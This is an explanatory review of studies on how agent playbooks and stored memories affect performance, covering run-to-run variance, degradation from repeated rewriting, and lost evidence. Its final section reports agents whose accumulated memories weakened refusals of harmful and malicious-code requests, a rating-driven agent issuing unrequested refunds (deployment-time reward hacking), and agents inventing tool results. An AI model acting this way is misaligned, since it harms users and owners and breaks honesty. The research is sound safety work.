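A growth run is one complete execution of the procedure that writes a playbook from a set of training tasks. Three ACE growth runs used Qwen3.8-27B on AppWorld with feedback from each test. The agent scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with the resulting playbooks, and 78.4 without one. The runs used the same tasks and differed only in task order and in the model's random choices while attempting them.

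Pham and colleagues report all 33 ACE runs:

| Model and benchmark | No playbook | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B, AppWorld, pass or fail | 78.4 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen 27B, AppWorld, each test | 78.4 | 82.5 | 58.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen 27B, WebShop | 44.4 | 59.0 | 58.9 | 63.0 |
| Qwen 27B, ALFWorld | 74.9 | 97.5 | 93.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen 9B, AppWorld, pass or fail | 19.8 | 13.5 | 40.1 | 11.5 |
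| Qwen 9B, AppWorld, each test | 19.8 | 40.3 | 17.3 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 9B, WebShop | 43.8 | 24.3 | 34.5 | 38.3 |
| Gemma, AppWorld, pass or fail | 70.6 | 15.9 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma, AppWorld, each test | 69.9 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 68.5 |
| Gemma, WebShop | 47.7 | 57.0 | 57.1 | 55.9 |
| Gemma, ALFWorld | 50.6 | 84.3 | 88.8 | 79.9 |

Retesting the same playbook changed its score by at most 5.0 points, so larger differences probably reflect the playbooks themselves. By that standard, 13 of the 33 playbooks raised the agent's score, 14 lowered it and six made no clear difference. On AppWorld, 11 of 18 lowered the score and only two raised it. On ALFWorld, the agent scored higher with every playbook than without one, though one playbook added only three points.

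Averaging three runs doesn't remove this much variation. The runs that scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 have a mean of 57.1 and a standard error of about 15 points, so another three runs could easily give a very different average. In the worst setting, where the three playbooks averaged 19.2, the researchers later built three more with up to ten passes over the training tasks instead of five. These averaged 64.0. The extra passes may have helped, but with so few runs the improvement could also be luck.

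Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its whole text instead of keeping separate entries, also varies between runs. Its three runs with Gemma on ALFWorld differed by up to 37.3 points. With the 9B model on WebShop, one run scored 13.2 points higher than the model did without a playbook, and another scored 14.0 points lower. Separate entries therefore aren't the cause of the instability, and rewriting the whole text doesn't prevent it.

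### Testing the explanations

The strength of the base model explains some of the disagreement. An agent that already completes 78.4% of its tasks can gain at most 21.6 points from a playbook but can lose far more, and one playbook lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score by 69.6 points. But strength alone is a poor predictor of a playbook's effect. In the ACE paper, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.1 started within a point of each other on the normal AppWorld tasks, yet DeepSeek gained almost three times as much. In Reflective Context Learning, agents that started around 80% still gained about five points with ACE, although a much stronger model wrote their lessons. With an AppWorld playbook, the weak 9B model did anywhere from half as well to twice as well as it did without one.

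Feedback matters more in Pham and colleagues' results. When the Reflector saw only pass or fail, eight of nine AppWorld playbooks did harm, compared with three of nine when it saw each test result. Under pass-or-fail feedback, all three models wrote versions of the faulty rule to always give an answer. In one Gemma playbook, a group of such rules made the agent answer 76.2% of the tasks that expected no answer, up from 44.6%. The agent succeeded on 16.1% of all practice tasks with that group in the prompt and 41.7% without it.

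But weak feedback doesn't always have this effect. In the ACE paper, DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 14.8 points on AppWorld when the Reflector's main feedback was whether the agent's code ran. One possible reason is that a crash gives the Reflector a specific problem to explain, but when an apparently successful attempt is marked only "fail", the Reflector has to guess what the hidden tests checked and may invent a cause.

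Luck in single runs could have inflated the ACE paper's gains, but it is unlikely to have produced them all. In the paper's AppWorld experiments with DeepSeek-V3.1, all nine offline versions of ACE completed more normal tasks than the base agent. These nine include versions with parts removed or different numbers of reflection rounds. If each had the same risk of harm as Pham and colleagues' AppWorld playbooks (11 in 18), the chance of none doing harm would be about 1 in 5,000. With the lower risk they found under detailed feedback (three in nine), it would still be under 3%. These estimates assume that the runs were independent and that the researchers reported all of them. Something about the original model or procedure probably made harmful playbooks less common.

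Pham and colleagues changed the ACE procedure when they used it. Zhang and colleagues had updated the playbook after every task, but Pham and colleagues updated it after every 16 tasks on AppWorld and every 32 on the other benchmarks. In a large batch, the Reflector can draw the same wrong lesson from many attempts before the agent has tried following it. But batches of up to three failures improved ACE's AppWorld scores in Reflective Context Learning, so larger batches aren't necessarily harmful. Pham and colleagues also hid the helpful and harmful counters from the agent and never gave the Reflector a reference solution. They didn't test these changes separately, so it isn't clear which matter.

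The consolidation study also changed the loop, by having ACE write its lessons from a fixed pool of attempts, some of them by other models. In the original loop, the agent uses the current playbook on the next training task, so a bad lesson can cause a failure that the Reflector then reviews. With a fixed pool, ACE can't correct its lessons this way. The fixed pool allows a fair test of how well different methods use the same evidence, but it removes one of ACE's possible advantages.

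Two implementations of the same method can give very different results on WebShop. In the consolidation study, GPT-5-Mini scored 39 with no memory, about 0 with an ACE playbook and 3 with a Dynamic Cheatsheet memory, and the researchers stopped testing both methods in that comparison. In Pham and colleagues' tests, ACE raised Qwen3.8-27B's average on the same benchmark from 44.4 to 60.3, and Dynamic Cheatsheet raised it to 64.3. A weaker model might benefit less, but a score near zero suggests that the playbook stopped the agent from buying anything or that something was wrong with the setup. In a later experiment in the consolidation study, ACE with GPT-5.4-Mini fell 17.6 points from its best WebShop score, so that best score was at least 17.6.

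A direct test would be to build the original ACE playbook several times with DeepSeek-V3.1, changing only the task order, and then repeat this with larger batches and pass-or-fail feedback. None of the three studies reports such an experiment, so the effects of the model, the feedback and the implementation cannot be fully separated.

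## How repeated updates degrade stored lessons

Suppose every rewrite of a playbook kept 98% of its useful detail. After 60 rewrites, about 30% would remain (0.98^60 ≈ 0.30), but someone comparing each version with the one before would see only small changes.

Repeated updates can degrade stored lessons unevenly. A model may copy an entry correctly many times and then drop half of it. It can also add false rules, which can make the agent perform worse than it would with no playbook.

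The consolidation study found both faults in ARC-AGI Stream, an environment where each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids and the agent must write a Python function that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles combine six families with seven transformations. The family determines which objects change, such as the largest one or those inside a frame, and the transformation determines how they change, such as by recolouring or mirroring.

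In one test, GPT-5-mini rewrote its memory 50 times while seeing a single puzzle, in which it had to recolour the largest object. The memory still mentioned size after the first rewrite, but after the last it contained an instruction to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", without naming the attribute.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 its failed attempts as well as its successes, expecting this to help it remove bad entries. Two of its five final entries described a rule for shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes, but no puzzle had such a rule. The researchers traced the rule to a line that recurred in the failed code and erased the leftmost cell of a row.

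### One pass against many updates

To rule out bad experience as the cause of bad memories, Zhang and colleagues had the model build two kinds of memory from the same trajectories. It wrote one kind in a single pass and revised the other after each batch of trajectories. On ALFWorld, agents scored 17 to 38 points lower with the repeatedly revised memories. The researchers suggest that early mistakes steer later updates, because the model reads its old entries while writing new ones.

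Memories were better when the model condensed trajectories from each of ALFWorld's six task types separately than when it condensed them all together. With streamed updates, batches that mixed task types degraded the memories more than batches of a single type.

A good memory can still get worse when a much weaker model keeps updating it. GPT-5.4 wrote a memory for ALFWorld, organized by task type, and GPT-5-nano then repeatedly updated it from the same trajectories. Three Qwen models of different sizes all did worse with the later versions, sometimes with a sharp drop from one test to the next. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 would have done the same damage if it had made the updates itself.

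### Scores that rise and then fall

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini update its memory after every four trajectories on ScienceWorld. For every memory size they tried, its score peaked at around step 20 and then declined until step 100, in some cases ending below the score without memory. Part of the decline may come from a software rule that dropped the oldest entries once the memory was full. This rule could have deleted useful early lessons even if no rewriting was faulty.

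The WebShop test used Agent Workflow Memory, a method that extracts reusable sequences of steps from trajectories. With a memory built from 8 examples, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 64% of 50 shopping tasks. With 128 examples, it succeeded in 20%, the same as without memory. Success did not drop like this when the model was given more raw trajectories, so the extra experience was not harmful in itself.

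A WebShop memory built from 128 perfect purchases shows how such a drop can happen. One of its workflows led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying anything, and deleting that workflow raised the success rate. The advice was reasonable, since the agent has to look through results to shop, but it didn't make clear when to stop.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether stronger models maintain their memory better. They ran four recent models on ARC-AGI Stream with OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, and let them freely inspect, revise and delete their memory entries. The table shows the percentage of 50 test puzzles that each model solved.

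| Model | No memory | Best score | Step of best score | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 32 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 64 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 64 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 128 | 18 |

All four models ended below their best score, but this comparison exaggerates the decline. The best score is the highest of several noisy measurements, so the final score would usually be lower even if the memory never got worse. With 50 puzzles, each score has a standard error of up to seven percentage points. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solved 11 fewer puzzles at the end than at their best, a drop of 22 points that is less likely to be due to chance alone.

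Three of the models fell to or below their scores without memory. Sonnet 5 did not, although the study describes every model as doing so. At step 400, it still solved four more puzzles than it did with no memory. Stopping the updates early would have been better for Sonnet 5, but even its memory at step 400 may have been worth having.

### Problems the agent could already solve

For the study's best-known result, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 build a memory from 19 ARC-AGI puzzles it had already solved without one, with the correct solution available at every step. When it updated the memory after each puzzle, it solved only 10 of the 19 after ten rounds, compared with 18 when it wrote the memory in one pass.

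The paper gives two failure rates for this drop, 54% in the abstract and 46% in the main text. Ten successes out of 19 is a failure rate of 47.4%, so the main text is about right, and the abstract seems to have swapped successes (52.6%) and failures.

When the experiment was repeated ten times, the average was 70.0% with one-pass memories and 55.8% with streamed ones. This 14-point gap is too large to be chance, but it is a third of the 42-point gap in the original run.

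The perfect starting score is also doubtful. The researchers chose the puzzles because GPT-5.4 solved them, but a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time. They later tested all 33 puzzles that it solved in at least half of ten runs without memory, and it averaged 58.5%. If it could reliably solve the original 19, they would be among the 33, and the average would be at least 79%. Some of the drop from 100% is probably a return to the model's normal performance.

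The results on the 33 puzzles are better evidence, because they include repeated runs without memory:

| Memory | Average accuracy (%) | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 33 |
| After one epoch | 55.1 | 22 |
| After ten epochs | 38.5 | 20 |

The 20-point fall in average accuracy is about eight times its standard error. After one epoch, average accuracy had hardly changed, but GPT-5.4 failed a third of the puzzles in every run and averaged about 83% on the other 22. The memory had made it more reliable on some puzzles and unable to solve others. By the tenth epoch, it averaged about 64% on the 20 puzzles it still solved at least once, so most of the later loss came from puzzles that it had usually solved with the early memory.

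### Which part of the update does the damage

Zhang and colleagues consider three ways an update can do harm: the model can lose information when it first turns an episode into a lesson, old entries can bias the lessons it writes next, and rewriting entries can degrade them slightly each time. To separate these effects, they gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and limited what it could see or change. The scores are for 50 new puzzles from the same families, tested after 400 steps with one puzzle per update.

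| What the model stores | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6 |
| Lessons that it can rewrite in place | 43.2 |
| New lessons only, written with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Lessons that it can add or delete but not edit | 64.0 |
| New lessons only, written with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Raw episodes with the correct code | 76.6 |

Forbidding rewrites raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and also hiding the old lessons raised it by another 20. With the old lessons visible, allowing deletion raised accuracy 14 points above the append-only version. These figures do not seem to support the study's claim that in-place rewriting is the most damaging single step. The study also reports no error bars for the three restricted versions. If each ran once, its standard error is about seven points, as large as the gain from forbidding rewrites.

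The case against rewriting is stronger when the other settings are included. The researchers also tried batches of eight puzzles, and a version in which the model could choose whether to condense anything:

| Puzzles per update | Condensing | Rewrite in place | Append only | Add and delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Required | 43.2 | 50.0 | 64.0 |
| 1 | Optional | 49.0 | 56.0 | 60.0 |
| 8 | Required | 47.8 | 56.0 | 66.0 |
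| 8 | Optional | 39.8 | 58.0 | 64.0 |

Forbidding rewrites helped in all four settings, by 10 points on average, and allowing deletion helped further in all four, by another 8.5 points. This pattern is much harder to attribute to chance than any single difference. It also suggests that a system that only appends, like the released version of ACE, avoids the damage from rewriting but misses the benefit of removing bad lessons.

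Hiding the old lessons helped when the model updated after every puzzle, but with batches of eight, accuracy was lower at both points where the researchers could compare. They think old lessons bias new ones but also show the model where new material belongs. The bias can build up over 400 updates with single puzzles but only 50 with batches of eight. Hiding the lessons is also impractical because the model can't tell what it has already written. With batches of eight, it therefore stored almost five times as many entries and eventually ran out of room in its input.

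The 6.6-point gap between the best restricted version and the raw episodes may come simply from turning exact code into prose, rather than from losing information in the first condensing. When the raw episodes described the solutions in words instead of code, accuracy was 70.4%, almost the same as the 70.0% with hidden lessons. Turning code into prose would matter less for tasks where the agent doesn't have to write a program.

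Updating less often also helped. When the model could rewrite its lessons and had to condense every batch, accuracy after 400 steps was 43.2% with one puzzle per update, 47.8% with eight and 59.0% with 32. With batches of 32, accuracy was slightly higher at step 400 than at step 100, so rewriting lessons doesn't always cause a lasting decline.

### Mixed, overextended and overfitted lessons

Zhang and colleagues also read the stored lessons and identified three faults: combining experiences that don't belong together, losing the conditions under which a lesson applies, and fitting a lesson too closely to the examples.

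In an entry about frames, misgrouping mixed instructions from different puzzle families. The source puzzle required the agent to keep the objects inside a frame and erase everything else. GPT-5.4 added instructions to look for an object of the same shape outside the frame and to paint the centre of the inner object in the outer one's colour. The shape comparison came from a second family and the painting from a third. No puzzle in the pool combined them, so an agent that followed the whole entry would fail even on the puzzles it was meant for.

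GPT-5.4 can recognise the six puzzle families. When it could keep raw episodes, it took 71 steps and 568 puzzles to store examples of all six without mixing them up. When it had to condense eight new puzzles at every step, it often merged different families. A model forced to generalise immediately may therefore write lessons before it has seen enough to know which experiences are alike.

Losing the conditions for when to apply a lesson did more visible harm in the memory built from the 19 puzzles. After ten passes, only one entry was left, an instruction to treat the largest object as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out the objects inside. The entry didn't specify when to do this. On a puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour, GPT-5.4 followed the entry and got none of the ten test grids right. Without memory, it wrote a short function that got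 all ten right.

The same problem builds up when one memory is used for a growing variety of tasks. In a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, the researchers compared a memory drawn only from the current task with one that also covered all the earlier tasks. The agent with the shared memory scored 203 points lower over the whole sequence. According to a language model's labels, the shared memory gained overgeneral entries about five times as fast and useless entries about 20 times as fast. Some labels may be wrong, but the difference in score doesn't depend on them.

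Overfitting has the opposite cause, too little variety. When the researchers repeatedly gave the agent puzzles from one family, it still solved those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations. Another frame entry also followed its examples too closely. Its first version included instructions to mirror the objects inside the frame. A later version replaced mirroring with recolouring, and the last replaced recolouring with moving the objects. Each rewrite swapped one transformation for another, when the entry should have recorded that the transformation varies from puzzle to puzzle.

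### Context length, prompts and forgetting

Models sometimes do worse just because their input is long. To test this, Zhang and colleagues filled the prompt with unrelated puzzles. Lengthening the prompt from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. When the extra puzzles came with solutions, a similar increase in length lowered accuracy by about two percentage points each for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5.

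This test can't measure the effect of the first 99,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 scored 38.6% without memory in the main experiment, ten points more than with the shorter padding. If the test puzzles were the same, the shorter padding had already lowered the score. A better reason to doubt that length explains the decline is that raw episodes worked better than condensed lessons, and performance didn't decline as raw episodes accumulated.

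The prompt could also be at fault, so the researchers used GEPA to improve the prompt of an agent whose streamed memory had degraded over ten epochs. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The improved prompt instructed the model to treat stored strategies as tentative hints, work out the rule from the examples first, and ignore any strategy that conflicted with its own reasoning. GEPA recovered much of the loss by making the agent rely less on its memory. A prompt like this is an easy way to protect against false lessons, but it probably also reduces the benefit of good ones.

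These declines resemble catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained on new tasks loses its ability to do old ones. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the two partly because the stored text contains false rules and the set of tasks does not change. They also found that mixing task types within a batch made the decline worse, whereas mixing old and new tasks normally protects a network from forgetting.

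Another of their arguments is weaker. They point out that the same trajectories do more harm when they arrive in sequence than all at once, but this is also true of catastrophic forgetting, which training on all tasks together usually avoids. They also found some ordinary forgetting in their tests, where a single switch to a new type of puzzle overwrote part of what the agent had learned. The practical difference is that replaying old tasks can restore a lost skill but may not remove a false rule, especially if the model has to fit the old examples into lessons that are already distorted.

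### Long growth without rewriting

As the ACE paper claims, separate entries protect a playbook from sudden erasure, but the playbook can still get worse as entries accumulate. The Curator reads the existing entries while writing new ones, so old mistakes can influence new lessons.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven memory systems, including ACE, over 400 steps and measured how far each had fallen from its best score by the end. ACE fell 50 points on AppWorld with GPT-5.4-mini, the largest drop for any system, and ten points with Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers conclude that every system degrades in at least one setting. But a noisy score will almost always end below its best even without degradation, so the smaller drops are weak evidence. ACE's 50-point drop is too large to be explained by noise, though it comes from a single combination of model and task.

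Pham and colleagues found a more mixed pattern when they let ACE make up to ten passes over the training tasks instead of up to five. They built three new playbooks this way in nine settings, and the table compares these with the standard playbooks.

| Model and benchmark | No playbook | Up to 5 passes | Up to 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B, AppWorld, pass or fail | 78.4 | 19.2 | 64.0 |
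| Qwen 27B, AppWorld, each test | 78.4 | 57.1 | 46.6 |
| Qwen 27B, WebShop | 44.4 | 60.3 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 27B, ALFWorld | 74.9 | 89.7 | 83.6 |
| Qwen 9B, AppWorld, pass or fail | 19.8 | 21.7 | 28.2 |
| Qwen 9B, AppWorld, each test | 19.8 | 22.4 | 17.7 |
| Gemma, AppWorld, pass or fail | 70.6 | 48.8 | 67.4 |
| Gemma, AppWorld, each test | 69.9 | 70.5 | 70.3 |
| Gemma, ALFWorld | 50.6 | 84.3 | 87.8 |

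Scores were higher with longer growth in five settings and lower in four. The average rose from 52.7 to 58.5, but most of the increase comes from the first row. Without that row, the averages are 56.9 and 57.8. Since playbooks from the same setting can differ by 50 points, these results are compatible with a small benefit, a small loss or no effect. They don't show the steady decline we would expect from the consolidation study.

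The playbooks may not have grown enough for a decline to appear. On AppWorld, ten passes amount to about 60 updates, compared with 400 in the consolidation study's longest runs. Pham and colleagues also stopped a run once a pass added less than 10% to the playbook, and the finished playbooks were 1.0 to 2.3 times as long as the standard ones. They didn't report scores for the same playbook at different stages, so a playbook's score could have risen and then fallen without the comparison showing it.

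Feedback on each test didn't stop the playbooks from causing problems as they grew longer. Even with this feedback, Qwen 27B scored 31.8 points lower with the long playbooks than with none, and the 9B model scored 2.1 points lower. Some of the lessons were still useful, since the researchers' method for selecting the helpful parts raised the scores to 84.9 and 32.3, respectively. The whole playbooks did badly because they put harmful lessons in the prompt along with the good ones.

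Appending to a playbook doesn't always make an agent worse. In tests by Ye and colleagues, ACE's playbook for FiNER grew more than sixfold after the first epoch, but accuracy changed little.

### Conclusions without their evidence

A false lesson is easier to correct if the agent still has a record of the experience it came from. Suppose the calendar agent's playbook contains the entry "Never offer afternoon slots to colleagues abroad", and the manager says it is wrong. If the agent still has the record of Priya's declined invitation, it can work out that the real problem was her time zone, but it can't work out the right rule from the entry alone.

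Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested this with small problems that have exact answers. In one example, a customer buys seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2, so the total is $46. The experiment proceeds as follows:

1. A false statement that the pens cost $27 leads the model to a total of $55.
2. The model continues the conversation for several turns and repeats the wrong figure.
3. A short note carries part of the conversation into a new session. A "lossy" note keeps the wrong total but not the prices and quantities. A "source-first" note keeps the prices and quantities but not the total.
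4. The user points out that the pens subtotal is wrong, without giving the right one.
5. The test counts how often the model then finds the correct total.

Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 never recovered the correct answer from the shortest lossy notes, but they recovered it in at least 99% of cases from source-first notes. Padding the lossy notes with irrelevant text to match the length of the source-first notes didn't help, so the difference came from the notes' content, not their length.

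The failure to recover the correct total is unsurprising, because it can't be recalculated without the prices. Both models declined to answer every time when the note was empty, but when it contained the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of cases and Grok in 57%.

A lossy memory was worse than an empty one for only four of the eight models Kwon tested this way, although the paper's subtitle states it as a general result. The other four, from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined to answer with either the lossy or the empty note. When the software required a number, those four repeated the old wrong total from the lossy note in 72% to 100% of cases. With an empty note, they still gave wrong numbers, but never that total. The conclusion left in memory thus replaced scattered guesses with one consistent error, which is harder to detect in later steps.

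Such an error can also spread when each session writes the memory for the next. Kwon planted a wrong subtotal at the start of an eight-step calculation. With lossy notes, Llama got an average of 7.3 steps wrong and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 7.0 wrong, while neither made any mistakes without the planted error. Source-first notes protected shorter calculations, but by the eighth step the list of purchases exceeded the 200-character limit, and neither model could recover the correct answer. Keeping the evidence therefore helps only while all the relevant parts fit.

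In most of these tests, Kwon chose what the notes would keep, but in one experiment a model wrote them from conversations of about 25 turns that contained an inconspicuous rule for calculating an amount. As the length limit tightened, ordinary summaries lost the rule, and the recovery rate fell from 46% to zero. When the model was instructed to keep whatever it would need to redo the calculation, the rate was between 56% and 82%. With ordinary summaries, the reading model also repeated the wrong amount in up to 39% of cases, whereas it always declined to answer when its memory was empty.

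On τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents that change orders in a simulated shop, lossy notes again made it almost impossible to correct a wrong order. But unlike in the earlier comparison, they were not clearly worse than empty memory for some weaker models, which also acted wrongly with no memory. The test problems also involve stored facts and calculations, not general lessons. The results support the idea that losing the evidence makes an error harder to fix, but they can't show how often this happens with playbooks.

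### How far ARC-AGI Stream resembles real use

Much of the evidence for damage from repeated updates comes from ARC-AGI Stream. Like a deployed agent, the model there meets different kinds of task in sequence, updates its memory after them and later relies on what it has stored. The main difference is that the environment provides correct solutions, which makes it easier to attribute a bad lesson to the updates rather than to faulty evidence. A deployed agent usually has less reliable feedback, which could make its lessons worse.

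Other features of the puzzles probably exaggerate the advantage of raw episodes. All the puzzles come from six families and seven transformations, so a stored solution often contains code that the agent can reuse almost unchanged. Four hundred puzzles with their solutions also take up only about 250,000 tokens, which recent models can read at once. Office tasks repeat less exactly and their records tend to be longer, so an agent would have to condense or discard some records sooner.

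The puzzles may also make misgrouping more likely than it would be in ordinary work, because they all look like coloured grids and the model has to discover the rule that separates one family from another. A calendar agent can usually tell from the request whether to book a meeting or cancel one. But it may have trouble telling which colleagues or circumstances a lesson applies to, and nobody will give it a complete list of the categories.

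The update schedule is another difference. In the main decomposition, the model had to turn every puzzle into a lesson and updated its memory 400 times. An agent that updates once a week from a large batch would rewrite its memory far less often. The declines on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop make it unlikely that the problem is specific to grid puzzles, but those are also simulations. None of these experiments followed a working agent over months of use, so they don't show how many updates a deployed playbook could go through and still be useful.

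## Safety behaviour as memory accumulates

A playbook can make an agent better at its tasks while making it less safe. Most systems choose lessons by task success, so refusals of harmful requests and honesty about failures can weaken without anyone noticing. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines "misevolution" as harmful change in an agent that modifies itself. The paper studies changes to weights, memory, tools and workflows, but only the memory experiments are relevant to playbooks.

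### How good ratings teach a bad habit

In this invented example, a shop's service agent saves each conversation along with the customer's rating. It counts a rating of 90 or more out of 100 as a success.

1. A customer's headphones arrive broken. The agent refunds them and gets a rating of 98.
2. A second customer asks for a refund after the deadline. The agent explains the policy and gets 15.
3. A third customer makes the same late request. This time the agent pays, and it gets 97.
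4. The memory now shows two refunds that succeeded and one explanation that failed.
5. A fourth customer only wants to know when the deadline is. The software retrieves the three earlier conversations because they are also about refunds. The agent imitates the successful ones and sends money that nobody asked for.

The lesson that refunds earn good ratings is true, so collecting more ratings would not correct it. The scoring is at fault, because the customer gives the rating but the shop pays for the refund. Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking, in which the agent follows a shortcut that was associated with high scores in the past, even though it works against the user or the owner. Reward hacking normally refers to behaviour a model learns during training, when its weights change, but here only the memory changes.

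Refusals can weaken even if nobody gives a misleading rating. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, write the usual rule for storing a lesson as

M(t+1) = M(t) ∪ { (q(t), s(t)) : r_task(t) > δ }

Here M is the memory, q is the task, s is the strategy the agent used, r_task is its score and δ is the score it has to beat. The rule has no condition about safety. If all the tasks are harmless, the stored successes are all examples of the agent doing what someone asked, with no justified refusals among them. When a harmful request later resembles one of those tasks, all the examples the software retrieves favour carrying it out.

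### Memories that agents built themselves

Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that condenses its past attempts into strategies and keeps them as memory. The agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through 50 software problems three times, and its success rate rose from 46% to 60%. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of them without the memory and 54.4% with it, while the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with memory, the agent neither refused nor wrote code that counted as a successful attack.

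The memory may not have caused the whole drop. The prompt with memory also had a line encouraging the agent to use strategies from earlier successful work, which the prompt without memory lacked. A fairer baseline would keep that line and leave the memory empty.

Qwen2.5-72B also refused less often after building a memory from programming exercises with AgentNet, which stores successful and failed attempts and retrieves similar ones. Its refusal rate fell from 46.3% to 11.9%, and the attack success rate rose from 53.1% to 75.0%.

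There is much less evidence on honesty. Shao and colleagues gave agents 30 tasks that required a tool and made sure the tool didn't work. With a memory of about 1,300 plans from earlier research tasks, Qwen3-Coder-480B invented a result in 73.3% of cases, up from 63.3% without memory. GPT-4.1 did so in 70%, up from 60%. Each increase is only three tasks, so either could be due to chance.

In another experiment, Qwen2.5-72B played both a service agent and its customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested the agent on ten questions after every tenth round. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This resembles the shop example, but it is one simulated run with a very small test.

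### Harmless tasks and harmful requests

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of memories built only from harmless tasks. Its offline part used Agent Workflow Memory, which stores reusable workflows. The agents learned from 812 web tasks or 269 household tasks and then faced harmful requests in the same kind of environment. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model carried out before and after it had a memory. BrowserART has 100 requests, the web part of Agent-SafetyBench has 657, and the household test, SafeAgentBench, has 269.

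| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
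| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, though some of the increases are small enough to be noise. It rose by an average of about 12 points on BrowserART, 3 on Agent-SafetyBench and 8 on SafeAgentBench.

For the online part, Zhao and colleagues used ReasoningBank, which extracts lessons from successes and failures as the agent works. In the household environment, they tested safety after every 20 tasks. The unsafe rate rose early for all seven models and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting rate. This suggests that the change lasts but does not keep growing with every new memory.

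They also ran Qwen3-32B for more than 800 steps on web tasks, and its unsafe rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%. This increase, which they describe as a continuing decline in safety, is only about 20 requests out of 657, and the same model's unsafe rate rose by 2.4 points with the offline memory. The long run is better evidence that the agent doesn't recover by itself than that hundreds of further steps make it much worse.

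### Longer prompts and more capable agents

Zhao and colleagues tested whether longer prompts alone could explain the decline. They removed the memory and had GPT-4o expand the system instructions until the prompt was as long as it had been with the memory. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests carried out with no memory, with a memory built online, and with the longer instructions.

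| Model | BrowserART: none / memory / longer | SafeAgentBench: none / memory / longer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 / 51.0 / 38.0 | 21.2 / 27.9 / 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 / 22.0 / 17.0 | 30.1 / 36.8 / 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 / 64.0 / 49.0 | 24.5 / 32.3 / 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 / 51.0 / 41.0 | 25.3 / 27.9 / 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 / 79.0 / 68.0 | 15.6 / 24.5 / 16.0 |

On BrowserART, the average rose from 41.2% to 53.4% with memory but only to 42.6% with longer instructions. On SafeAgentBench, longer instructions slightly lowered the average. Length alone therefore explains little of the decline in safety in these tests. However, the added text included clarifications and constraints, which could have made the agents more careful. Unrelated lessons of the same length would have been a stricter test.

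GPT-4o also became less safe when Zhao and colleagues let the agent retrieve more memories for each task, even though each memory was harmless by itself. This fits their explanation that the memories push the agent towards acting, but the longer prompts could also have contributed.

Another explanation is that memory makes the agent better at everything, including harmful tasks. An agent that attempts a harmful task and fails doesn't add to the unsafe rate. If memory helps it succeed, the rate goes up even if the agent was never inclined to refuse.

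Annotators examined cases that became unsafe once the agent had a memory. In the household tests, they attributed between 18% and 39% of these cases, depending on the model, mainly to the memory correcting the format of the agent's output. On BrowserART, the share was between 0% and 17%. They attributed the other cases to general task-completion routines, or to actions that are safe in most settings but dangerous in a particular one. Part of the increase in unsafe cases in the household tests therefore reflects greater ability more than lost caution, although the harm to a user would be the same.

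### Mixed results on a broader measure

Cheng and colleagues found a less consistent decline. They had Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.2 build memories from harmless science, mathematics, tool-use and coding tasks, with only right-or-wrong feedback. They then froze each memory and measured trustworthiness, the share of test items on which the model met requirements for safety, privacy, truthfulness, fairness or robustness. This measure covers much more than refusing harmful requests.

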